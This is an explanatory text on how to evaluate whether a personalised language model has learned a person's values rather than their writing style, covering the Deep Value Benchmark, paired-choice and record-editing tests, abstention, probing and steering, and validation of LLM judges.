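The Deep Value Benchmark applies this design to values. Ashkinaze and colleagues built it from 11 values, 20 pairs of surface features and eight areas of life.

Six of the values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as avoiding harm, correcting past errors and being truthful. The other five, including tradition and security, come from Schwartz's list. The researchers rewrote all eleven as principles for an AI agent. They left out Ross's duty of gratitude because it was unclear what a grateful agent should do.

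To find surface features, the researchers had GPT-4o propose pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal forms of address. After removing duplicates, they had 38 pairs. Crowdworkers rated how shallow each pair was, whether most people would favour one option, and how widely the preference would apply. The researchers kept 20 pairs that scored on the shallow side and did best on the other two measures. When raters took a side, they classified values and the selected features correctly 91% of the time.

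The eight areas, which include healthcare, law and education, came from descriptions of start-ups that make AI assistants. A US government database of occupations supplied typical tasks for each area. A language model then wrote scenarios in which an invented user chooses between two AI agents, as in this example about legal work.

| Stage | One agent | The other agent | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
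| Examples | Avoids harm and gives frequent updates | Corrects past errors and gives few updates | Always the agent that avoids harm |
| Test | Avoids harm and gives few updates | Corrects past errors and gives frequent updates | The model has to predict it |

The model saw 5, 20 or 40 examples and then one test question. The benchmark has 400 combinations of values, features and areas. Each combination has ten test questions for each number of examples, which makes 12,000 prompts. The researchers randomised the order of the options and asked every question in a new conversation. The score, the deep value generalisation rate, is the share of test questions on which the model predicted that the user would choose the option with their earlier value rather than the one with the earlier surface feature.

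Across nine models, the rate was 0.30. The researchers also tried two other prompts on a smaller sample of questions. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step and give a short rationale. In the other, they told it to follow the user's underlying values over their shallow preferences when the two conflicted.

| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
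| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| All models | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Reasoning made the models rely even more on surface features, perhaps because their rationales often mentioned those features. Instructing the models to follow values led to a statistically significant improvement in six of the nine, but none of them reached 0.5. Larger models did no better overall than smaller ones from the same family. The number of examples made almost no difference, as the rate was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with both 20 and 40.

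The particular value mattered more. The rate was 0.51 when the user had favoured tradition and 0.42 for universalism, which here means considering everyone's welfare and not just the user's. It was lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. Models were more likely to follow values they rated as distinctive and less likely to follow values they rated as popular, although Ashkinaze and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. These differences would be hard to explain if the models had ignored values, so the values had some influence on the predictions.

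### Is 0.30 a failure?

The benchmark has no wrong answers, because the value and the surface feature predict every one of the user's earlier choices equally well. The examples therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, like Ana's twenty votes. The user is also invented, so nobody can ask them what they would have chosen. A forum post about the benchmark, *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, calls the result "worse than chance", and Ashkinaze and colleagues also compare the models with chance. These comparisons make it sound as though the models gave wrong answers 70% of the time.

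This also explains why more examples didn't help. Forty ambiguous choices contain no more information than five about which feature matters, so there was little reason to expect the rate to rise much.

A rate of 0.5 isn't a standard of correctness either. Si and colleagues treat it as the point at which a model favours neither feature, and they note that a user could have intended either one. An ideal predictor probably wouldn't score 0.5. If 55% of real people in the user's position would stick with the surface feature, the most accurate predictor would choose it every time and score 0. If 55% would stick with the value, the most accurate predictor would score 1.

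Real people sometimes choose by surface features. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates what influences users when they choose between chatbots' answers. All else being equal, a user with average tastes picks an answer that scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy over one that scores 3 only 73% of the time. About 16% of users give accuracy no weight. Users' tastes in links, emoji and tables vary so much that many want the opposite of what the average user wants. For some of these users, a prediction based on formatting would be right. However, choosing a chatbot's answer usually has no consequences, and people may pay more attention to values when they choose a lawyer or spend a charity's money.

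Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say they deliberately tested a worst case, that values don't always guide choices, and that comparisons between models may be more useful than the raw rates. Their best reply to the objection is the experiment with explicit instructions. Telling models to follow the user's values removed the ambiguity from the task, yet the average rate was still only 0.33.

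This reply has some merit, but the instruction doesn't specify which features count as values, and in some scenarios the answer is debatable. In one published example about legal work, the agent that avoids harm also keeps the user informed, and the text says this transparency may help prevent problems. A model could reasonably infer that the user wants frequent updates because they reduce the risk of harm. It would then predict that the user prefers the agent in the test question that sends frequent updates and finds potential errors, which the benchmark scores as following a shallow preference. It is unclear how many scenarios have this flaw. It could account for part of the low rate, but it seems less likely for features such as forms of address.

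The published validation studies don't show how people do on the same task, which would be useful to know. In one, 20 crowdworkers were told which of two values a user preferred and predicted the user's choice with 91% accuracy. In the other, 21 crowdworkers were told which combinations of value and feature the two options were meant to express, and matched the combinations to the options correctly 98% of the time. No one in either study had to infer a value from a list of past choices, or choose between options that set the value against the surface feature. People given forty ambiguous examples might score 0.8, or 0.3 like the models.

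The models did as well as people on the two validation tasks, with 95% and 99% accuracy, so they could recognise a value in an option once the prompt had named it. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to infer the value from the user's choices. If so, a developer might get better results by asking Ana for her priorities than by letting the model infer them from her votes.

There are two other reasons the results may not carry over to Ana's model. The benchmark puts all its examples in the prompt, whereas a developer might fine-tune Ana's model on her records. It also leaves out the values in Schwartz's list that concern a person's own interests, such as achievement, pleasure and power. Those values may be the hardest for models to follow. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* found that models were harder to steer towards priorities that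 conflict with their prosocial defaults.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published replication with 2026 models. Newer models are much better at many kinds of reasoning, but they may not do better on this test, since the larger of the nine models did no better than the smaller ones and step-by-step reasoning made results worse.

The benchmark is good evidence of what these models tended to assume when a record was ambiguous. An evaluator who finds a similar confound in Ana's votes has reason to suspect that the model of her follows the wording, and can check by giving it choices in which the wording and her values point different ways. Because Ana is a real person, she can say which answers are right.

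### Building the choices for a real person

1. Look for confounds in the records. For each of Ana's past votes, the evaluator notes which priority the winning proposal served, who wrote it, how blunt it was and what it cost. Any votes in which these features came apart are especially valuable. If Ana twice supported a glossy patient-care proposal over a blunt one for publicity, the likelihood ratio is 9 × 9 = 81. A model that had those two votes in its records and still follows blunt wording has made a mistake, whereas a model with only ambiguous votes has made an unlucky guess.

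2. Write about fifty pairs of options in which two priorities conflict. Some should be questions on which Ana is likely to disagree with other sensible trustees. A few should test priorities that a chatbot wouldn't choose by default, such as keeping a donation for her own hospice when a neighbouring one needs it more.

3. Ask Ana what each option means to her. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* notes that the same scenario may raise different values for different people. The evaluator might regard a website as publicity, while Ana thinks of it as patient care because frightened families look there first. If so, the pair doesn't test what the evaluator intended.

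4. Write every option in both styles. The blunt version of one might be "Hire a physio. £38,000. Sixty patients a year." The glossy version could be "For £38,000, a dedicated physiotherapist would help sixty patients each year to rediscover the joy of movement." Someone else should check that the facts are the same in both, since a glossy version can easily promise more than a blunt one.

5. Get Ana's answers before she sees the model's. She reads the options in plain wording, and answers again a month later. The evaluator sets aside pairs on which she changes her mind.

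6. Put each pair to the model twice, in separate conversations. The patient-care option is blunt in one and glossy in the other, and the other option always has the opposite style. The evaluator randomises the order of the options and leaves the model's records alone, because changing those is a different experiment. An unpersonalised model answers the same questions.

Wording might sway Ana too. To check, the evaluator can give her more pairs in the two styles, using each pair only once because she would remember it. If she often picks the blunt option, a model that does the same is predicting her behaviour correctly. Whether the model should pick that way when acting for her depends on what she and the evaluator agreed to count as a right vote.

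If Ana judges written replies instead of options, the evaluator again has to vary position and style separately, since people tend to judge them together. In *AI and My Values*, participants generally found it easy to spot an "Anti-User", a model meant to express the opposite of their values, even when they didn't know which model was which. One said the content made it obvious. To test whether Ana can recognize the opposite view from its content alone, the evaluator should write it in Ana's own clipped style.

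### Reading the results

Suppose 48 pairs survive these checks, and Ana's model answers as follows.

| Model's choices in the two versions of a pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Ana's option both times | 31 |
| The blunt option both times | 10 |
| The glossy option both times | 2 |
| The option Ana rejected both times | 5 |

When Ana's option was blunt, the model chose it in 31 + 10 = 41 pairs, or 85%. When her option was glossy, the model chose it in 31 + 2 = 33 pairs, or 69%. An evaluator who tested the model only on proposals like those in Ana's records would have reported 85%.

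The model's choice changed with the wording in 12 pairs, and in 10 of them it chose whichever option was worded bluntly. If wording had no consistent effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the model probably has some bias towards blunt options. But in most pairs it chose Ana's option however it was worded, so blunt wording can't fully explain its choices.

The 33 matches with glossy wording still don't prove that the model has learned Ana's priorities. If the unpersonalised model matched her on 30 of the same 48 pairs, missing six that Ana's model got right and getting right three that Ana's model missed, the difference could easily be luck. Swapping the wording has ruled out one rival explanation, but most of the model's success could still come from giving generally sensible answers.

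The most useful new pair is one where the remaining explanations predict different choices. Here, that means a pair where Ana departs from the sensible default. Amin and Singh studied a formal version of this problem, in which the experimenter has only a limited set of situations to choose from. They found that choosing the situation expected to reveal the most at each step is close to the best possible strategy. If the evaluator also suspects that Ana's model just favours whatever the head of nursing proposes, the next pair could have the head of nursing ask for a new office and the publicity firm offer to pay for a nurse.

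## Changing what the model knows about the person

The paired questions above change the wording of the options. An evaluator can also keep the questions fixed, edit Ana's records, and see which answers change. If the model has learned from the records that Ana puts patient care above publicity, reversing that priority in them should change its votes, but removing her bluntness should not.

### Four edits

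1. Rewrite her history in a neutral style and keep the content. "No. Fix the roof first." becomes "I am against this proposal, because the roof repair should come first."
2. Reverse a fact that reveals her priority and keep the style. "Nurse. Skip the gala." becomes "Gala. Skip the nurse."
3. Swap in another person's records, such as the treasurer's, and still tell the model that it is answering for Ana. Evaluators use a similar swap to check judges, but here it tests the personalised model itself.
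4. Remove the records altogether.

The questions should cover topics Ana has never written about, and her answers to many of them should differ from those of both the treasurer and most sensible trustees. Each explanation of the model's success then predicts a different pattern.

| Why the model matches Ana | Neutral style | Priority reversed | Treasurer's records | No records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
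| It has learned her priority | No change | Changes | Changes where the two disagree | Changes where she departs from the usual answer |
| It picks options that sound like her | Changes | No change | Changes if the treasurer writes differently | Changes |
| It gives generally good answers | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| It relies on a group stereotype | No change, unless her wording revealed the group | No change | Changes if the treasurer belongs to another group | Changes |
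| It recalls her stated opinions | No change | Changes only on the matter she wrote about | Changes only on matters in either person's records | Changes only on matters in her records |

No single edit distinguishes between all five explanations. The reversal comes closest, because only a model that has learned the priority should change its votes on new matters.

Removing parts of the records can also show which ones the model uses. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models under four conditions: no personal information, a profile only, retrieved conversations only, and both. The same four conditions would show whether Ana's model depends on her autobiography or on her emails.

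### A worked example

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice differs before and after an edit. Some answers would change even without an edit, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The evaluator therefore runs the model twice on the unedited records and subtracts the share of answers that differ between those two runs from the flip rate for each edit.

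Suppose Models A and B each answer 100 questions that set patient care against publicity. Each question has one bluntly worded option and one glossy one, and the patient-care option is the blunt one in half of the questions. The flip rates are invented.

| Edit | Model A | Model A, minus re-run | Model B | Model B, minus re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (run again) | 8% | – | 6% | – |
| Neutral style | 32% | 24 | 9% | 3 |
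| Priority reversed | 10% | 2 | 46% | 40 |
| Treasurer's records | 38% | 30 | 44% | 38 |
| No records | 31% | 23 | 27% | 21 |

Model A depends on Ana's style and Model B on her priority. An evaluator who had tried only the treasurer's records would have found the two models almost equally sensitive to whose records they were given, and might have concluded that both had learned a lot about Ana.

Subtraction slightly understates the effect, because random changes sometimes cancel a real one. If r is the re-run flip rate and f is the share of questions on which the edit changes the model's usual answer, then

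observed flip rate = f × (1 − r) + (1 − f) × r

so f = (observed − r) / (1 − 2r). For Model B and the reversed priority, this gives (0.46 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.12) = 0.45. More than half of Model B's usual answers therefore stayed the same when Ana's priority was the opposite, and these probably owe more to general good sense than to her records.

The evaluator should also check the direction of the changes. If 42 of Model B's 46 changes went from patient care to publicity, they fit the reversal, but if 23 went each way, the edit only made the model's choices less consistent. The evaluator should also use more than one repeat to measure the re-run rate, since 8 flips in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

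Running the model again on the same prompt measures only its randomness. Any change to a long prompt may change a few answers, so the evaluator should also try an edit that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the messages. If reordering changes 9% of Model B's answers, the 9% that changed after the neutral rewrite is no evidence that Model B uses her style.

### A stranger's records can do harm

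Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, examined what a swap measures. Their model had to assign a news article to one of 15 categories, given six articles from the user's history. They left the language model unchanged and trained a small add-on that fed it a compressed version of the history.

| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
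| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in text | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The user's own history raised the score by only 2.3 points over a model trained to work without any. Replacing that history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points, but most of the drop came from the harm done by misleading articles, so it overstates the benefit of personalisation. Hiding the history lowered the score by 4.8 points, which also overstates its value, because the model had never learned to work without it.

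Much of the harm came from differences in topic. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the articles with their category labels, the gap between a user's own labels and a random user's was still 8.7 points, or 86% of the original. They also tested people whose data the model had not trained on, and found that a user's own history beat a similar user's by 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so it may have had no advantage.

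Sorting news is very different from making decisions for someone, and the histories were short. But the treasurer's emails are presumably about invoices, and a model may change its answers just because it has lost all of Ana's emails about the wards. A better donor would be another retired nurse on a hospice board who writes about the same things but ranks them differently.

### The same fact in different forms

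An evaluator who wants to give the model a fact about Ana must decide how to present it. The best evidence that this choice matters comes from studies of groups.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The requests signalled the user's race or gender through a first name, a past conversation or an outright statement, or signalled race through dialect. For each question, the researchers measured how much the answer differed from the one the model gave without the signal.

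The resulting shifts had an average correlation of about 0.66 when different signals indicated the same racial group, compared with about 0.98 when the same kind of signal indicated different groups. How the request conveyed the user's race therefore mattered more than which race it was. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, using only one signal would have given a different answer from the majority of signals about which group fared better.

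This is partly because the signals also changed the text. Reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) added the topic of earlier conversations, which Tonneau and colleagues report was also an important predictor. The model OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from African American dialect, yet the dialect changed its advice more than the other models' advice. So a change in wording can alter a model's answers even when the model draws no detectable conclusion about who is writing.

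Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models. They tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of attribute and task. They found significant differences in 20 combinations when users stated the attribute in their own message, in 9 with real conversation histories, and in only 1 with a name in the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation).

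Weeber and colleagues also report correlations between signals, which are above 0.9 rather than 0.66 because they correlated the answers themselves, which depend mainly on the question, while Tonneau's team correlated the changes that the signals caused. The changes are the better measure of personalisation because they leave out much of the question's effect, as subtracting each question's average does when testing digital twins.

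### Adapting, role-playing and forecasting

The instruction that accompanies the information matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, to four models. They covered 13 combinations of country and language and compared three ways of mentioning the country:

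- Adapting: "I am from Egypt."
- Role-playing: "Answer as if you are from Egypt."
- Forecasting: "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

As a control, the models also answered in the local language with no country named. The score is the distance between the model's ordinary English answer and the country's real survey answers, minus the distance between its prompted answer and those survey answers. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a positive score means the prompt brought the model's answer closer to the survey answers.

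| Model | Language only | Adapting | Role-playing | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting did best for three of the four models, though the gains were modest. GPT-5.4 started at a distance of 0.343, and forecasting reduced it by about a fifth. The low scores for adapting aren't necessarily failures, since a user who mentions a country may not want the model to guess their opinions from it.

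Models did best on topics where countries clearly differ, such as religion. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, forecasting with GPT-5.4 improved the answers by only 0.010 to 0.025, and forecasting with Qwen3-235B made them worse. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar differences more easily than small ones between similar countries.

All three studies are about groups, and none tested whether a model had learned one person's values. Wedgwood's team say their benchmark concerns aggregate distributions rather than any individual's beliefs. The studies' numbers don't apply to Ana, and neither does the result that forecasting works best, because a developer would give her model far more information than the name of a country.

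The evaluator should vary the form of the test here too. Ana's priority can appear as a plain statement ("I put patients before publicity"), as a set of votes, and as a remark by a colleague, with each then reversed in turn. If only the plain statement changes the model's decisions, the model can follow a stated priority but hasn't inferred one from her behaviour. The evaluator should also use the same instruction for every edit, matching the one the model will be given in practice, because "What would Ana decide?" and "Answer as Ana" may produce different votes from identical records.

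Even telling a model plainly what a person is like may not be enough. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models that had to infer people's personalities from their writing often drifted back towards average answers when the person was distinctive. Giving the models the person's true personality scores helped, but only GPT-4 used them convincingly.

### When the records contain no answer

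The removal edit can also test whether the model's answers reflect missing evidence. Once the evidence is gone, a good model of Ana should indicate that it can't predict what she would want.

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) found that models rarely hold back in this way. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people, typically a job and a hobby or two. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the person or describing their home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims by how well the three facts supported each one.

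Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported. On average, 31% of claims had no basis and another 10% relied on a stereotype, such as a software engineer living in a minimalist flat. The unsupported share was 27% for gifts, which the models could base on a stated hobby, and 58% for homes.

The tasks account for part of this. Describing a stranger's home from three facts requires making things up, and a letter of recommendation has to praise something. The ratings also came from a single judge, although a human annotator agreed with it on whether claims were supported for 95% of a sample of 400. But the models could distinguish guesses from evidence when the task required it. When Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer about the person, with evidence for each point, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect.

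Abstention tests whether the answers of Ana's model depend on her records. Suppose the model writes "Ana would choose the staff" when it has her full records, and the evaluator then removes everything about care and publicity. If the model gives the same answer with equal confidence, its first answer isn't evidence of learning and may have been a lucky guess. The evaluator should offer a third option, "The records don't say", and count how often the model picks it.

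| | Gives a decision | Says the records don't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | 88 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Evidence about care and publicity removed | 81 of 100 | 19 of 100 |

In this invented case, the model's behavior barely changes when its evidence is removed. The evaluator needs both rows because a model that always abstained would do perfectly on the second and be useless on the first. A reasonable guess is fine if the model labels it as a guess, as in "Most hospice trustees would choose staff, but I have nothing from Ana on this."

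The test should also resemble the model's real work. A model that abstains on a multiple-choice question might still invent a preference while drafting Ana's letter to a donor, given that the models behaved so differently when asked directly.

Surface cues alone can give away the answers to some questions. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether models keep up with users' changing preferences, checked for this by showing each question to five models without the full history. An evaluator can use the same check to drop questions about Ana that any model gets right without her records.

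### Faults in the edits

A neutral rewrite may remove more than style. Arefin and Hammad found details of personal life in 81.6% of the histories in their Twitter study, and their rewriting instructions removed these along with the slang. If a rewrite changed Ana's "My mother died on that ward" to "The ward is important", it would delete the reason for her priority, and a model that had learned her values might well change its answers.

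Language models also have their own editing habits. According to *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models that rewrote personal stories cut first-person pronouns and common function words, and instructions to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. This is an even bigger problem for the reversal, which is supposed to leave the style alone. It is safer for a person to change the few words that express the decision.

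The evaluator can check both the content and the style of a neutral rewrite. To check the content, one reader lists what Ana decided and why from the original messages, and another does the same from the rewritten ones. To check the style, the evaluator can compare word patterns, as Spohn and colleagues did when they looked for the word pairs that distinguished each simulated personality's prompts.

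A reversed record may also be implausible. If one message says "Gala. Skip the nurse." and nineteen others argue for nurses, the model could reasonably treat the odd message as a joke or a lapse. In the news study, replacing one or two of the six articles changed accuracy by at most about half a point. The evaluator should therefore reverse every message that bears on the priority, then ask someone who doesn't know Ana whether the result reads like one person's correspondence. A retired ward sister who consistently prefers galas is unusual but possible. She might believe, for example, that publicity pays for nurses later.

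A fine-tuned model stores what it learned about Ana in its parameters, so editing her files afterwards doesn't change the model, and the developer has to train a new one for each edit. Results also vary between training runs. When Romanova's team repeated one run with the same settings, accuracy moved from 74.5% to 73.5%. The difference between two models trained on the same unedited records therefore serves as the equivalent of the re-run flip rate. With three training runs for the original records and three for each of the four edits, the evaluator needs fifteen models.

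### Looking inside the model

Editing text always risks changing more than one thing, so it would help to examine or alter the model's internal representation of Ana directly. Researchers have two main methods. In probing, they train a simple classifier to predict a fact about the user from the numbers inside the model as it processes a conversation. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to those numbers and check whether the output changes.

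Earlier researchers built probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a model's internal state with 94% to 98% accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on only the word patterns in the same conversations, and it reached 92% to 98%. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these attributes. Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user internally.

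Probes may also fail on natural conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at a user's attributes. The probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

Steering gives more direct evidence because it shows that changing a model's internal state changes its behavior. Holmov and colleagues developed a method that learns a compact summary of what a model infers about its user, then edits that summary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute. A standard steering method flipped 21%. A random pattern of the same size, which serves as a baseline like the re-run rate, flipped 13%. But the edit also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes, and the method's advantage was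 smaller in the other two models.

Probing and steering can disagree. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a pattern in a Gemma model that barely distinguished true statements from false ones, scoring 0.596 where chance is 0.5. Steering with that pattern still changed the model's behaviour. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information or doesn't use it.

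None of this work has tested for one person's order of priorities. The attributes in Holmov's study include political orientation and trust in AI, but not which things someone would give up for others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* steers models towards individual value profiles. It takes these profiles from a questionnaire and combines them with prompts that target the relevant values. This can make a model express given values, but it doesn't test whether a model has inferred them from someone's messages.

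For now, internal evidence can only supplement the four edits, and it requires access to the model's internals. An evaluator could create records for many invented trustees, half who put care first and half who put publicity first, and find the internal pattern that distinguishes the two groups. The evaluator would then push Ana's model towards the publicity group. If her priority is represented in that pattern, its votes on care against publicity should flip far more often than under a random push, while its votes on unrelated matters, such as the accounting software, stay the same.

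## Combining the results into a verdict

An evaluator who runs all these tests on a model of Ana will usually find that some results disagree. A judge might rate the model highly even though it fails on new choices, or the other trustees might reject replies that match Ana's votes. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement and give weak evidence the same weight as strong evidence. Psychologists have a method for deciding which measures to trust, but it needs scores for many people rather than one.

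### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, start from the observation that every score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. If classmates rate a pupil as both courteous and honest, the pupil may have both traits, or the classmates may simply like the pupil. To separate these explanations, the tester measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every score with every other. Campbell and Fiske then look for four things:

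1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods correlate well above zero.
2. They correlate more highly than measures of different traits by different methods.
3. They also correlate more highly than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses. (This is informative only with three or more traits.)

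Many tests fail. In data from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but each rating correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each pupil, which psychologists call a halo effect.

The methods should be as independent as possible. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies this kind of matrix to language models' answers to personality questionnaires. The researchers relied mainly on people to rate the models' behaviour, because language-model judges might share the biases of the models they were rating. For the same reason, a judge from the same family as Ana's model is a poor second method.

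### Forty people and a misleading judge

Suppose a developer builds personalised models of 40 people, and an evaluator gives each model four scores. One value score is the share of the person's held-out choices that the model predicts, and one style score comes from an authorship metric. The other two come from a language-model judge that rates values and style in a single prompt. These are the invented correlations between the scores across the 40 people.

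| | Values, from choices | Style, from metric | Values, from judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, from metric | 0.10 | | |
| Values, from judge | 0.20 | 0.40 | |
| Style, from judge | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The judge's value score should correlate more strongly with the choices than with the judge's own style score. Instead, it correlates at 0.20 with the choices (95% interval −0.12 to 0.48) and at 0.70 with the style score (0.50 to 0.83), so the judge is probably rating style, or a general impression, under both headings. The intervals are wide because there are only 40 people, but they don't overlap. The value score also correlates at 0.40 with the authorship metric, which suggests that the judge is rating style rather than a general impression, but 40 people are too few to distinguish 0.40 from 0.20 with any confidence.

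The correlation between the choice score and the authorship metric is only 0.10. This is evidence against defending the judge on the grounds that style and values go together here because a person with ten thousand messages gets a model that is better at both. If that were so, the choice score and the authorship metric should also be strongly correlated. The developer should use the same underlying model for all 40 people, because *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores often just reflect model size.

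If Ana is the only person studied, the evaluator can look for the same fault across replies by checking whether the judge's value ratings follow its style ratings more closely than they follow her decisions.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error lowers correlations, so perhaps the 0.20 is low only because the scores are noisy. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random error, and the evaluator can estimate it by taking the measurement twice and correlating the results. The standard correction is

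corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both reliabilities are 0.8, correcting for noise raises the 0.20 to 0.20/√(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.25. If the judge's style score is equally reliable, the 0.70 rises to 0.88, so noise doesn't explain the gap. Both reliabilities would have to be about 0.29 for the correction to raise 0.20 even to the uncorrected 0.70.

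The correction is only as good as the reliabilities used in it. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists. A common reliability coefficient, based on how consistently the checklist items agree with one another, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so it mostly measured the set of answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. An evaluator who took a reliability of 0.3 for both measures from another study would "correct" a correlation of 0.20 to 0.67. It is safer to estimate reliability on the same 40 people and report the uncorrected correlation as well.

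Repeating a measurement also can't reveal an error that occurs every time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that averaging repeated scores from models marking student essays made the scores more stable but no more accurate. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes treating random error more thoroughly by estimating each trait from several questions and building the matrix from those estimates. Fitting a statistical model of this kind usually requires far more than 40 people.

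### Separating opinion from style in the score

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) goes further than most benchmarks in separating what a person thinks from how they express it. In its tests, language models imitate social media users, people in Telegram chats and characters from novels. Annotators label each test item with the main capability it requires. Three capabilities concern content (consistent opinions, memory and reasoning) and three concern expression (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure).

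When a model writes a reply, however, the judge gives it a single score from 1 to 5 for opinion, logic and style together. The "opinion" result therefore partly measures style, even though its items mainly concern opinion. The multiple-choice version has a similar problem on social media, where the wrong options are other users' real replies and may differ from the right one in both opinion and style.

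Models ranked in nearly the same order on every capability. Du and colleagues conclude that stronger models improve fairly uniformly, but a shared scoring method could produce the same pattern. The paper is also inconsistent about what models do badly. Consistent opinions are among the strengths in its results, but unstable opinions are among the main failures in its conclusion.

An evaluator can get cleaner results by scoring values on the decision alone and measuring style with a separate metric. A judge that has to rate both should use a separate prompt for each. Sunkavalli found that separate prompts halved the halo effect in essay marking, although there was no credible evidence that the models' halo effect had been worse than trained human markers'.

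The judge also needs to change its verdict when the meaning changes enough to warrant it, and keep it when only the style changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that changed only the style, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the meaning enough to change the correct verdict. A judge that gave every claim the same verdict would score 100% on the style edits and 0% on the meaning edits, so an evaluator should report both figures and never average them. For Ana, the style edit would be a neutral rewrite and the meaning edit would be a reversed decision.

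Checks like these are still uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that research on language-model judges has paid little attention to construct validity and mostly tested whether the judges' verdicts look plausible and agree with people's.

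### What each kind of evidence contributes

| Evidence | What it measures | Rival explanation it can exclude | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | Match with real decisions | Good sense and stereotypes, if the model beats those baselines | Style and values may coincide in the records | Low, plus a retest |
| Text metrics | Resemblance of wording | None alone, but they help detect copied style in other scores | They can reward a reversed decision | Almost nothing |
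| Language-model judge | Fit with a reply, profile or rubric | None until the evaluator has checked it against Ana | Favours certain styles and its own opinions | Low, plus Ana's ratings of about 80 replies |
| Acquaintances | Whether replies pass as Ana's | Polish that impresses only strangers | They rely on style and only partly know her priorities | Several people's time |
| Ana's own verdict | Whether she endorses the output | A right decision for a reason she rejects | She may miss errors or be persuaded | Weeks of her attention |
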